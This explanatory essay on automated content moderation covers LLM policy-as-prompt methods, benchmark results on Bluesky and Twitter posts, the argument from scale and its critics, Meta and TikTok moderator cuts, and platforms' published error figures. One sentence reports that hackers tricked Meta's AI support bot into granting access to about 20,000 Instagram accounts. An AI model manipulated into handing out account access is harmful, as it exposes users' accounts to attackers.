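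A large language model (LLM) can do the forum's job without a few thousand labelled comments. The forum writes a prompt that contains its rule on personal attacks, the comment and an instruction to choose a label. The model returns the label and, if the prompt asks for them, its reasons. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) at the audio company Spotify named the method in *Policy-as-Prompt*. They describe it as moving a policy's meaning from the labelled data to the wording of the prompt, which then has to express all of it.

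Meta released an early model of this kind, Llama Guard, in December 2023. It was meant for conversations between people and AI systems, not for social media posts. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) explains that the model's prompt lists numbered categories of forbidden content, followed by the conversation and the form the answer should take. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and then lists any categories that apply. An operator can still set a threshold by using the probability that the model assigns to the first word of its answer as a score.

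Inan and colleagues assembled 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, trained Llama Guard on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. They wanted the model to apply whatever categories its prompt contained, even if they differed from those in its training data. So in some training examples they deleted the category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe".

Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, and supply their own policy. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, or a shopping site to find fake reviews. The model works through the policy step by step before giving a conclusion, and the developer can inspect that reasoning.

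Willner argued in his talk that it hardly matters whether the reasons a model generates for its decisions reflect its true reasoning, because they help people fix the prompt. If the model misjudges a comment, the policy writer can ask why, rewrite the unclear sentence and try again. That is a good argument for policy writers, but a user whose post was removed also needs assurance that the stated reason produced the decision. Palla and colleagues note that the internal workings of LLMs remain largely opaque, so nobody can fully give that assurance.

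### Editing a rule instead of retraining a model

Consider again the woman who greets her friend with a slur for the group they both belong to. Suppose Meta's rule bans the word, and its policy staff then decide to allow affectionate uses like hers.

With a classifier, the staff would have to write new instructions for labellers, find old comments that contain the word, have people relabel them, retrain the model and test it. Palla and colleagues say that relabelling old data is often impractical. Willner estimated that retraining takes thousands or tens of thousands of examples, and said that platforms' classifiers therefore typically don't match their current rules. With an LLM, the staff could add a sentence to the prompt and apply it to the next comment. They could also test three versions of the sentence on last month's comments before choosing one. Willner compared the old way of drafting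 policy to astrology because writers had to guess how moderators would respond to their words.

The new sentence would not give the model any information about whether the two women are friends, and it could affect decisions that the staff never meant to change. A careless phrase in a prompt applies to every post, so it can have a much larger effect than one careless label in a large set of labelled examples.

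Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's phrasing matters, using 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. Moderators had labelled each text as acceptable or as a violation of one category, such as hate or self-harm. The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the texts using several versions of one policy. They kept the meaning as constant as they could and varied the punctuation, layout and length. A version with bullet points and sections produced the most accurate decisions, and a wordy version produced the least accurate. The policy's file format also made a difference.

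In their most troubling result, Palla and colleagues found that two versions of a prompt with almost the same accuracy gave different labels to some of the same texts, which they call predictive multiplicity. One version had altered punctuation and was 78.90% accurate, while the other was more concise and was 78.97% accurate. A company that looked only at average accuracy would see no reason to prefer either, but its choice would decide whether some users' requests went through. Two equally accurate classifiers can also disagree about particular cases, but with a prompt, a small edit is enough to cause such disagreement.

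An LLM computes its answer from the relationships among all the pieces of text in the prompt, including their positions. Rewording a rule or moving an exception from the end of a policy to the middle therefore changes the computation, even if the meaning stays the same to a human reader. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse when the relevant information moved or the prompt grew longer. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the platform may not control the whole prompt, since the company that built the model can set instructions that outrank the moderator's.

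A platform can manage some of this by testing several phrasings before it adopts one, and by logging each edit to a prompt with the reason for it, as Palla and colleagues recommend. They also warn that policy writers may gradually come to favour rules that a model handles easily over rules that suit a community. Their finding that neatly structured text works best gives writers a reason to do so.

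### A test on Bluesky posts

GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and playlist requests are an unusual kind of post. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, ran a more demanding test on 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled the posts themselves according to Bluesky's rules, then compared recent models with the labels from Bluesky's own moderation service, which combines software with human moderators.

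On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. That is nearly triple the 0.22 that Bluesky's service scored.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Bluesky's moderation service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

About 27 of the 1,000 posts broke a rule. Gemini found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 acceptable posts. Bluesky found about three and wrongly flagged none. Much of the difference could reflect caution by Bluesky, since a company anxious to avoid wrongful removals would accept low recall. Bluesky may not give precision and recall equal weight, as F1 does. The figures are also rough because the sample contained so few violations.

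The results of another part of the test are harder to explain as caution. Majumdar and colleagues picked 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had acted on, and judged that about 35% of them broke the rules. Gemini found 87% of those violations, and 80% of the posts it flagged were real violations. Bluesky had necessarily missed all of them, because the researchers chose only posts it had left alone. The models can therefore find many violations that the existing service misses. The test could not show whether they would do so on a live network, which has conversations and videos as well as single posts.

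The experiment also varied how much detail the prompt gave. Models given only category names and short definitions flagged far too many posts. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the share they flagged. When the level of detail changed, 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same, which suggests more stability than the Spotify test did. But when fewer than 3% of ordinary posts break a rule, a change in even 4% of decisions can matter a lot.

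Majumdar and colleagues also tested the models with ten past decisions for each label instead of rules. Gemini did almost as well this way, with an F1 of 0.59. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, took over six times as long per post because it also had to process the example images.

Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's model, reached an F1 of only 0.14 when working from its own list of harms, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from. It also flagged 15% of a set of harmless posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts. Putting Bluesky's policy in the prompt raised its F1 to only 0.24. Training on one fixed set of categories seems to have made the model worse at following another, despite the original design. The ability to follow any policy given as an instruction therefore needs to be tested in each model.

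### Using the methods together

Running an LLM on every post is expensive. Gemma 4 handled about 49 posts with images per minute in the researchers' set-up, with the full Bluesky policy in its prompt. Bluesky carried roughly 3.7 million posts a day during the study period, so about 50 such set-ups could keep pace. A network a thousand times larger would need about 50,000. OpenAI acknowledges that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and costly to run across a whole platform, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

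Designers therefore put the methods that need less computing power first. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology, then passes it to a larger model that reasons from the policy. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a similar system for video, in which a "router" forwards only high-risk items to an LLM that can process images. Meta uses LLMs later in the process. Kayyali notes that the company said in January 2025 that it had begun using them for a second opinion on some posts before acting on them. A second opinion can prevent wrongful removals, but neither a second opinion nor a router can recover a violation that the first stage missed.

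Some designs combine features of these methods. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes keeping a library of past cases, each with a label and its own similarity threshold. The software compares a new post with these cases, and the label of every case whose threshold is exceeded counts as a vote. Staff can change the policy by relabeling cases, without retraining a model or rephrasing a prompt. This resembles matching, but the software compares meaning, whereas PhotoDNA compares appearance. The design avoids the problem with wording but shifts the work back to the people who label the cases.

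The main differences affect what a platform has to prepare and which mistakes it should expect.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | A list of fingerprints and a distance threshold | Copies and near copies of listed items | Misses new or heavily altered material, and blocks legitimate uses of a listed item |
| Classifying | Thousands of labelled examples, with new labels and retraining when a rule changes | New posts that resemble labelled violations | Repeats the labellers' errors and confuses similar wording with similar meaning |
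| Policy-as-prompt | Detailed written rules, a capable LLM, labelled posts for testing and more computing power per post | New posts that fit a written description, even without past examples | Changes some decisions when the wording changes, and flags too much when the rules are thin |

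## The argument from scale: why machine learning is offered as the answer

Companies that use matching, classifiers and language models know that all three make mistakes, but they use them anyway, mainly because people post so much. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of moderators who share their work with a model, calls scale the most important argument for some form of automation.

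Mark Zuckerberg made the best-known case for the argument in April 2018, when two Senate committees questioned him after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. The Washington Post counted about 23 references to AI in five hours of testimony. In the US Congress transcript, Zuckerberg recalls that when Facebook started in 2004, he and his roommate had no software that could look at posts, so they relied on users to complain. By 2018, software could find some kinds of material before users reported it. Of the ISIS and al-Qaida content that Facebook took down, software flagged 99% before any person saw it. Hate speech was harder to detect because it depends on nuances of language, but he was optimistic that AI would be able to detect some of them within five to ten years. Until Facebook could automate more of this work, he said, it would have "a higher error rate than I am happy with".

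Zuckerberg was therefore offering automation as a cure for mistakes as well as a way to get through the work. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. People post far more than human reviewers could check.
2. Harmful posts can do their damage within minutes.
3. Reviewing harmful posts damages the people who do it.
4. Human reviewers apply the same rules inconsistently.
5. Software is fast and consistent, and it keeps improving.
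6. So software should do most of the work.

The five premises are largely true, but they support automating some parts of moderation much better than others.

### More posts than people can read

Zuckerberg told the senators that people posted photos or sent messages on Facebook's services about 100 billion times a day. The company had about 15,000 people working on security and content review, and planned to have more than 20,000 by the end of the year. To check every item, each of those 20,000 would have had to review five million a day.

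That comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is because the total includes private messages. Photos are a fairer test. In *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* (2019), Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, cites a report that people upload 350 million photos to Facebook every day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each could check 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, so Facebook would need over 120,000 reviewers on duty every day for photos alone. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (2022), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a US think tank, mentions 720,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it once would take 90,000 people a full eight-hour shift each.

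Nearly all platforms therefore publish first and filter later, as *The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018) describes. In 2009, 150 of Facebook's 850 employees could still work through complaints one click at a time. As Facebook grew, it handed much of that work to contractors.

But nobody has to read everything. Gillespie quotes Del Harvey, Twitter's vice president of trust and safety, who supposed in 2014 that 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone. That would leave about 150,000 risky tweets a month, or 5,000 a day, which eleven people could read at a minute per tweet. The hard part is finding them among the 500 million posted each day. If software found them all but also flagged 1% of the harmless tweets, people would have to read five million a day. At ten seconds per tweet, that would take about 1,700 people, a large department but one that a big company could hire.

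The volume of posts is an overwhelming reason to let software search and sort them. The case for letting software also decide what to do with the posts it finds is weaker and has to rest mostly on the other premises.

### Posts that cannot wait

Some harm happens too quickly for human reviewers to stop. No team could have blocked 1.2 million uploads of the Christchurch video in a day. Fraud can be just as quick. In March 2026 Meta described how one of its newer systems had stopped an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action looks harmless by itself, and a reviewer who connected them the next day would have been too late.

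Zuckerberg's 99% figure is weaker evidence of speed than it seems. It covers only material that Facebook eventually removed, so it leaves out whatever the company missed. It also doesn't measure how long the removed posts had been up.

Many other posts can wait. If the woman's affectionate slur under her friend's photo did break a rule, leaving it up for another day would do very little harm. A platform can treat urgent and less urgent cases differently, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) offers a way to check whether one does, by measuring the delay between a post and the label Bluesky's moderators attach to it. Labels that arrive in large numbers within seconds are probably automatic, while delays of hours or days suggest that people are involved. The pattern differs from label to label, which suggests that Bluesky automates some kinds of decision more than others.

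Speed is also a drawback when the decision is wrong. A badly chosen threshold affects every user at once, while a reviewer who misunderstands a rule affects only the posts in one queue. When the software is unsure, a platform can limit how far a post spreads until someone has looked at it. This is a little slower, but it makes a mistake easier to undo.

### What reviewing does to people

Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who worked at TikTok for three years. Ouazar said that moderators see a lot of pornography and terrorist material, as well as child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse, and that she will never let her own children use the app.

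Gillespie notes that employers often grade reviewers on speed as well as accuracy, which adds to the strain. Reviewers usually see an image or post without its context, yet users expect them to show cultural sensitivity. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that critics have called Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, a "sweatshop" for mistreating poorly paid staff. Volunteer moderators also suffer, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* cites research on their emotional labour and risk of burnout.

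Even Gillespie, who is sceptical of automation, takes the argument from scale seriously. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022) quotes him as writing that, given the harm to people, automation may be the only ethical way to moderate, "even if it is done poorly".

Better pay, more time per item and good counselling would reduce some of the harm, but no working arrangement makes it safe to watch child abuse all day. The premise is very strong for that kind of material. Matching already spares reviewers from seeing the same picture repeatedly, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the jobs it wants to give to AI.

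The premise applies much less to the rest of the queue. Reading a slur between friends is unlikely to traumatise anyone, and human judgment matters most for posts like that. Automation doesn't end exposure either, because people still assess new abuse images for hash lists and label examples for training. A reviewer replaced by software no longer has to see the images, but she also loses her income. EFF, the digital rights group, agrees that moderation is a dangerous job but rejects the idea that robots should do it instead.

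### Eight cases and no agreement

In Dave Willner's experiment, 12 Facebook employees agreed on only about 40% of images, which is good evidence that reviewers are inconsistent. Masnick and his colleagues once had a conference of content moderation specialists act as moderators for an hour, and the specialists did not agree unanimously on any of the eight cases they were given.

Unanimity is a demanding standard, though. If 100 people each independently sided with the majority 95% of the time, all 100 would agree on fewer than one case in 100. Masnick doesn't report how the votes split, so the specialists may have nearly agreed on some cases and divided evenly on others.

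People disagree about simpler rules too. *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* discusses a game by David Turner called *No Vehicles in the Park*, which gives players that one rule, some instructions for interpreting it and a short series of cases. Players still can't agree on what the rule forbids.

Software can largely remove the inconsistency that comes from tiredness. But two alert reviewers may also differ because they understand the rule differently, and software can only apply one of their readings to everyone. This makes outcomes more predictable, which has some value to users.

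Consistency can also make errors worse. Gillespie distinguishes idiosyncratic mistakes from systemic ones. If 10,000 reviewers each have their own blind spots, some of their mistakes will be scattered, and a second reviewer may catch them. A single model repeats its mistake every time the same kind of post comes up.

### Has the software improved enough?

The window in Zuckerberg's five-to-ten-year forecast runs from April 2023 to April 2028. The forecast looked poor at the start of that period. *Ethical scaling for content moderation* (Udupa, Maronikolakis and Wisiorek, 2023) presented evidence that existing machine learning methods were severely limited in keeping pace with hateful language online.

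Detection software looks much better now than it did in 2018, when Gillespie could fairly write that the best of it struggled even when given an exact target. Recent language models found most of the violations in a sample that Bluesky's own service had missed entirely. Meta reports that its newest systems make fewer mistakes than its reviewers and work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier systems covered about 80 languages.

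As the software improves, so do the people trying to get around it. Zuckerberg described the fight against Russian influence campaigns as an arms race. A scammer can use a language model to reword a message a thousand times at little cost. Reviewers could never keep up with this, which makes automated detection more necessary, but software that tests well now may do worse later as evasion methods change.

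The scale of moderation justifies using software to look for violations and to handle copies, spam and frauds that nobody would defend. These may be most of the decisions a platform makes. It doesn't follow that software should decide what counts as hateful, or whether a particular joke is cruel. The best-known criticisms of automation are about decisions like these.

### Size and scale

Gillespie's objection starts with a distinction between size and scale, which he introduces with a passage from Paul Dourish, who studies computing and society. In Dourish's example, ten million cells are many cells, but talking about them is different from talking about an arm, because a change in scale changes which objects there are to consider.

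The members of an early forum could argue about a difficult case together. A service with a billion users has many overlapping communities whose values conflict, and no moderator can know them all. A Facebook policy manager told Gillespie that "there's no such thing as a true edge case", because everything imaginable happens every week. A decision about one photo therefore also applies to hundreds like it.

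Companies responded by making moderation into a procedure that strangers could repeat. They had to turn users' complaints into data. In Gillespie's example, a viewer's "Ugh! That's terrible!" becomes a code for hateful content and a time stamp in a video. Policy teams had to turn general principles into instructions that a contractor could apply in seconds, and something gets lost at each step. Once people are already sorting items into categories, software looks like the obvious next step.

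A thousand separate forums could carry as many posts as one huge platform while each kept its own rules and moderators. The need for one company to apply one rulebook to every post therefore comes from how the company chose to grow, not from the number of posts.

In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020), Gillespie writes that AI seems a perfect answer because moderation needs human judgments that nobody wants humans to have to make. He grants that companies justify automation by the enormous size of their platforms, and that this makes it seem inevitable. But he questions whether we should let software moderate, even if it could do so effectively.

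His earlier account gives a reason. Moderation decisions are judgments about value, meaning and offence, and often an answer is right only for a particular community that has argued about its standards. People keep reopening those arguments. If software settles them by applying a fixed version of the standards, the community loses part of its say even when the software is accurate.

This is a serious objection to automating contested decisions, but it applies almost as strongly to industrial-scale moderation by people. It has little force for a known image of child abuse, where there is nothing left to debate. It works best as a reason to involve communities in writing and revising the rules, whether people or machines apply them.

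### A technical fix for a social problem

Christian Katzenbach, a communication researcher and one of Gorwa's co-authors, criticises the promise that AI will solve society's key problems. *AI will fix this* (Katzenbach, 2021) introduces a collection of articles on how companies increasingly present AI as the solution. He treats this turn to AI as a political development and a way of talking, as well as a technical change.

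Katzenbach (2019), writing in *Busted*, a book on internet myths, places Zuckerberg's testimony in a long tradition of technological fixes, which offer functional solutions to social or political problems. Critics also call this approach technological solutionism, a term popularised by Evgeny Morozov, whose 2013 book Katzenbach cites. Katzenbach argues that filters may get better at identifying hate speech but will not stop people from hating one another. They will not find a balance between free expression and protection that everybody accepts either, because no such balance exists. Talk of AI as a fix also draws attention away from the people who label the training data and from the commercial interests of the companies that build the models.

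Katzenbach is right about the slogan, but a careful defender of automation can accept nearly all of this. A filter that stops most fraudulent advertisements is useful even if people go on committing fraud, just as police officers are useful even though they don't end the causes of crime. Katzenbach himself thinks that humans using AI might fix some things. His criticism matters most when a company answers a question about its rules with a promise about its software. In 2018 a senator asked Zuckerberg where Facebook draws the line between political argument and hate speech. Zuckerberg mainly described how well AI could detect each kind of content and how soon it would improve, but better detection would not have told the senator where the line was.

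### Is good moderation at scale impossible?

Masnick goes further and claims that moderation at scale is impossible to do well, whoever does it. He calls this his impossibility theorem, a play on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting system can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

He gives three reasons. First, people will usually think a platform was wrong to remove their posts. Second, moderation depends on judgment and context, and rules written for huge numbers of posts leave little room for either. Third, even a tiny error rate produces many errors at high volume. If Facebook made the right decision on 99.9% of its 350 million daily photos, it would still make 350,000 mistakes a day, and a journalist could easily find a few and ask why the company had missed them.

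Masnick offers no proof, and parts of the argument have little to do with scale. Users of a small forum also resent losing their posts, and any two people can disagree about taste. If 350 websites each had a million photos and the same error rate as Facebook, together they would make as many mistakes as Facebook does. Courts also decide many cases and get some wrong, but people judge them by how often they err, how badly, and whether anyone corrects the mistakes. Few conclude that large countries can't have good courts.

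This criticism doesn't affect the part about context, which is close to Gillespie's point. One set of rules for a billion people will fit some of them badly, and a small forum can avoid that problem. Masnick's conclusion is also more modest than his title. He doesn't want platforms to stop moderating, and he thinks they can do it better. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* (2021) explains that the claim is meant to set expectations, especially for politicians who see a problem online and assume that more technology will solve it. If the claim is right, there is equal reason to doubt that more reviewers will solve it.

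### What critics would do instead

Defenders of automation can fairly point out that hiring people to read every report doesn't guarantee careful decisions. As late as 2014, Twitter claimed that a member of its trust and safety team reviewed every user report, which Gillespie finds hard to believe. If the claim was true, each report can't have received much attention. Even Bluesky, which is tiny beside Facebook and uses human moderators as well as software, acted on only about 12% of the violations in a random sample of posts.

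Some critics have no replacement to offer. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the technology writer Charles Arthur, who says we disapprove when people moderate, because the work traumatises them, but complain about lost jobs and accountability when AI does it. Heer agrees that Meta can't win, but he blames the company's own decisions to build such large platforms and give them so many features open to abuse. He also sees no way for Meta to be both a household name and a manageable size. That may be a good argument for limiting the growth of the next platform, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about today's posts.

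Masnick would prefer to give users more control over what they see, but he admits that most don't have the time or desire to keep adjusting their settings.

The more practical proposals divide the work between software and human moderators. In 2022, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* described a growing consensus for this approach, in which software might, for example, pick out posts for moderators to review. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* gives moderators more power by letting them write rules for when to trust the model. A forum might let the model remove comments that contain certain insults but require a person to check everything else. Moderators can then choose a different balance between false positives and false negatives for each kind of post.

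In these designs, software handles the volume and people keep control of the decisions they care about, so a platform can address the argument from scale without accepting all of its conclusion. The designs still require enough people to do the human share of the work, and in 2026 the largest companies were reducing that number.

### Meta's reviewers in 2026

Meta announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors. It said AI was suited to moderating graphic material, and also drug sales and scams, because the people behind those sales and scams keep changing their tactics.

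In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of the review work that people used to do. Hutchinson (2026) relays the report in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* and says Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, at least for some kinds of content. His headline gives the figure as a share of staff, but the target in his article is a share of tasks. If the remaining tasks are the slow ones, the share of staff replaced could be much smaller than 90%.

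Hutchinson also mentions that hackers recently tricked Meta's AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The incident shows how one weakness in an automated system can affect thousands of people before anyone fixes it, though it isn't evidence of how well Meta's software judges posts, because the bot's job was to help users.

In November several Meta employees described the results to Aisha Down of the Guardian. Layoffs had left "skeleton teams" to review content, and some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. The employees said the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that broke no rule. Users found it harder to get these mistakes corrected, even if they knew someone at the company.

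*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) adds figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The rise is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence about AI because the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it may have become better known.

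Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made fewer mistakes than people and found more violations. It added that users could appeal, and denied any political bias.

Both accounts could be true. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 decisions are easy and 100 are hard. Reviewers get 45 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones wrong, for a total of 65 mistakes. Software gets 18 easy ones and 35 hard ones wrong, for a total of 53. The company can truthfully report 18% fewer mistakes, while employees who deal with the hard cases see far more of them go wrong. Meta's average isn't enough to tell whether something similar happened there. The layoffs complicate the comparison further, because if a company brings in new software and also removes the people who used to correct it, some of the resulting errors come from removing those people.

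### TikTok's cuts, and the work that remains

TikTok has been cutting moderators for longer and has explained less about why. In August 2025 it announced plans to lay off hundreds in London. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports that a new round in July 2026 reached Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe, including about 300 job cuts in Dublin. The total for this round would overstate the effect on moderation, because the more than 450 people laid off in Indonesia worked in the technology unit of an online shopping business.

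In August TikTok decided to close its Nashville office and lay off 250 employees. The move affected moderation staff and was due to take effect on 5 October (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*).

The company did not attribute the July cuts to AI. It told The Straits Times that it was reorganising its trust and safety work and concentrating parts of the workforce in "key operating hubs". Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reports that the company similarly explained the American cuts by saying it wanted to be more efficient while keeping users safe.

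Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, found that the platforms were moving part of the work elsewhere as well as turning to AI. *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that TikTok planned 320 new posts in Dublin, although about 300 workers would still go overall. This matters for the argument from scale because a moderator's job may be cut when the work moves to another country, which is no evidence that software can do it.

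TikTok was already using automated detection for over 97% of the more than 188 million videos it took down in the second quarter of 2026, Elton reports. Ouazar says moderators protect the public from what gets past the software. If close to 3% of the removals were not automated, that was about 5.6 million videos in three months, or roughly 62,000 a day.

Meta also expects some people to keep reviewing content. They will handle appeals over lost accounts and play a key part in deciding whether to report a user to the police.

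## Accuracy: what the published error figures show

Meta reports that its software makes fewer mistakes than its reviewers, but its employees complain about how often the software goes wrong. It is hard to judge between these accounts, partly because the same system can look excellent or poor depending on which error rate is quoted. Violations are rare on most platforms, which greatly affects the percentages.

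Suppose people publish a billion posts and 0.1% of them, or one million, break the rules. A system catches 90% of the violations and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning it wrongly removes 0.1% of allowed posts. It removes 900,000 posts that break the rules and 999,000 of the 999 million that don't. Despite the low false positive rate, its precision, the share of removed posts that broke the rules, is about 47%.

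In general, if $r$ is recall, $f$ is the false positive rate and $\pi$ is the share of posts that break the rules,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table below keeps the software the same and changes only $\pi$.

| Share of posts that break the rules | Violations removed | Allowed posts removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000,000 | 900,000 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,000,000 | 990,000 | 90% |
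| 0.1% | 900,000 | 999,000 | 47% |

To reach 90% precision in the last row with the same recall, the system could wrongly remove only about one in 10,000 allowed posts. Precision measured on a test set full of abuse is therefore a poor guide to how the system will perform on ordinary posts.

### Meta's precision figures

In December 2025 Meta published its precision for the first time, reporting more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of that year. It also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content.

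The 0.1% figure sounds better only because it is calculated over hundreds of billions of items, nearly all of which nobody would consider removing. Someone whose post has been removed would want to know the precision.

*Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale's article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Together that is more than 570,000 a day.

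Meta estimates these counts separately for each type of harm and then adds them up. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it does this because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. The same imbalance limits what anyone can learn from overall precision. If Facebook removed 300 million spam posts with 93% precision and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with only 60% precision, overall precision would still be 92%, even though 3.2 million of those 8 million posts were removed by mistake. Meta needs a precision figure for each harm to calculate its total, and those figures would be far more useful to users than the average.

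Meta's notes on the metric reveal other limits. It covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, and the samples come from "multiple languages" that Meta doesn't name. Meta's own labellers decide whether each sampled removal was correct. If they misread the woman's affectionate comment the same way the reviewer who took it down did, its removal is counted as correct.

Meta's management formally vouched for the company's enforcement statistics in its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), but that report covers the last quarter of 2021, long before Meta published a precision figure.

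The newest figures are slightly better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were mistakes seems to have fallen from about 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's precision has barely changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had very briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the last quarter of 2025.

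Precision also leaves out violations that stay up. Nightingale quotes Meta's claim to have cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis during 2025, the year it relaxed its rules. Social Media Today objects that a company that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes of this kind and let more harm through. It is right about the arithmetic, since halving removals at the same precision also halves wrongful removals without making the system any better. Fewer removals alone can't explain the rise in Instagram's precision, but a higher threshold could have produced it while lowering recall.

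Prevalence ought to show whether that happened. Meta reports that it stayed much the same for most kinds of harm in the first half of 2026. On Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views, which Meta credits to LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. That would be a success for automation, but Meta had also announced in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Because Meta changed its enforcement and its measurement at about the same time, outsiders can't tell which change caused the drop.

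In the last quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better training for the reviewers who label its samples, so users had not necessarily seen more nudity than before.

### YouTube's removals in 2020

Appeals are another way to look for wrongful removals, and YouTube produced unusual figures on them in 2020. Normally its software found suspicious videos and sent them to people for a decision. Then the pandemic kept its 10,000 reviewers at home, as Search Engine Journal reports, and YouTube let the software act on many videos by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) presents this as a deliberate choice to put safety first. The company had to risk removing either too much or too little, and it chose to remove too much.

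The figures below combine removals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* with appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
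| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | about 25% | about 50% |

Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) noted that appeals had doubled, but removals had nearly doubled too, so creators were hardly more likely to appeal than before. The share of appeals that succeeded also doubled, which is better evidence of a problem than the number of appeals.

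Even so, these numbers are not enough to calculate an error rate. The reinstated videos make up 1.4% of the removals, which is a minimum because many people with a good case never appeal. If the appealed removals had been typical, about half of all removals would have been wrong, but people probably appeal more often when they have a good case. The true rate could be almost anywhere between 1.4% and about half. Search Engine Journal's statement that a "significant proportion" of the removed videos broke no rule may be true, but the appeals don't establish it.

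MyJoyOnline reports that YouTube also adopted stricter automatic rules for violent extremism and child safety, and removals for extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from YouTube's decision to be cautious, so this was not a clean comparison between software and people.

### A random day on Twitter

Outsiders can label a random sample of posts themselves instead of relying on a company's figures. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *HateDay* with tweets from 21 September 2022. They drew 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where people mainly tweet in English, 240,000 in all. Three trained people labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

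The researchers then tested two small LLMs and publicly available classifiers, including Google's Perspective API. Each model ranked the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful. The researchers scored the rankings by average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve. A model scores 100% if it ranks every hateful tweet above all the others. A random ranking's score is roughly the share of tweets that are hateful.

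The models averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that cover known difficulties. They averaged 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Some of this drop is again due to how rare hate is in ordinary tweets. A random ranking would score only about 0.7% on them, and much more on a test set where hate is common. So 9.4% is far better than chance, and the fall from 87.2% exaggerates how much worse the models became at telling hate from other speech. The low score still matters to a platform, which has to moderate posts at the rate at which they actually occur.

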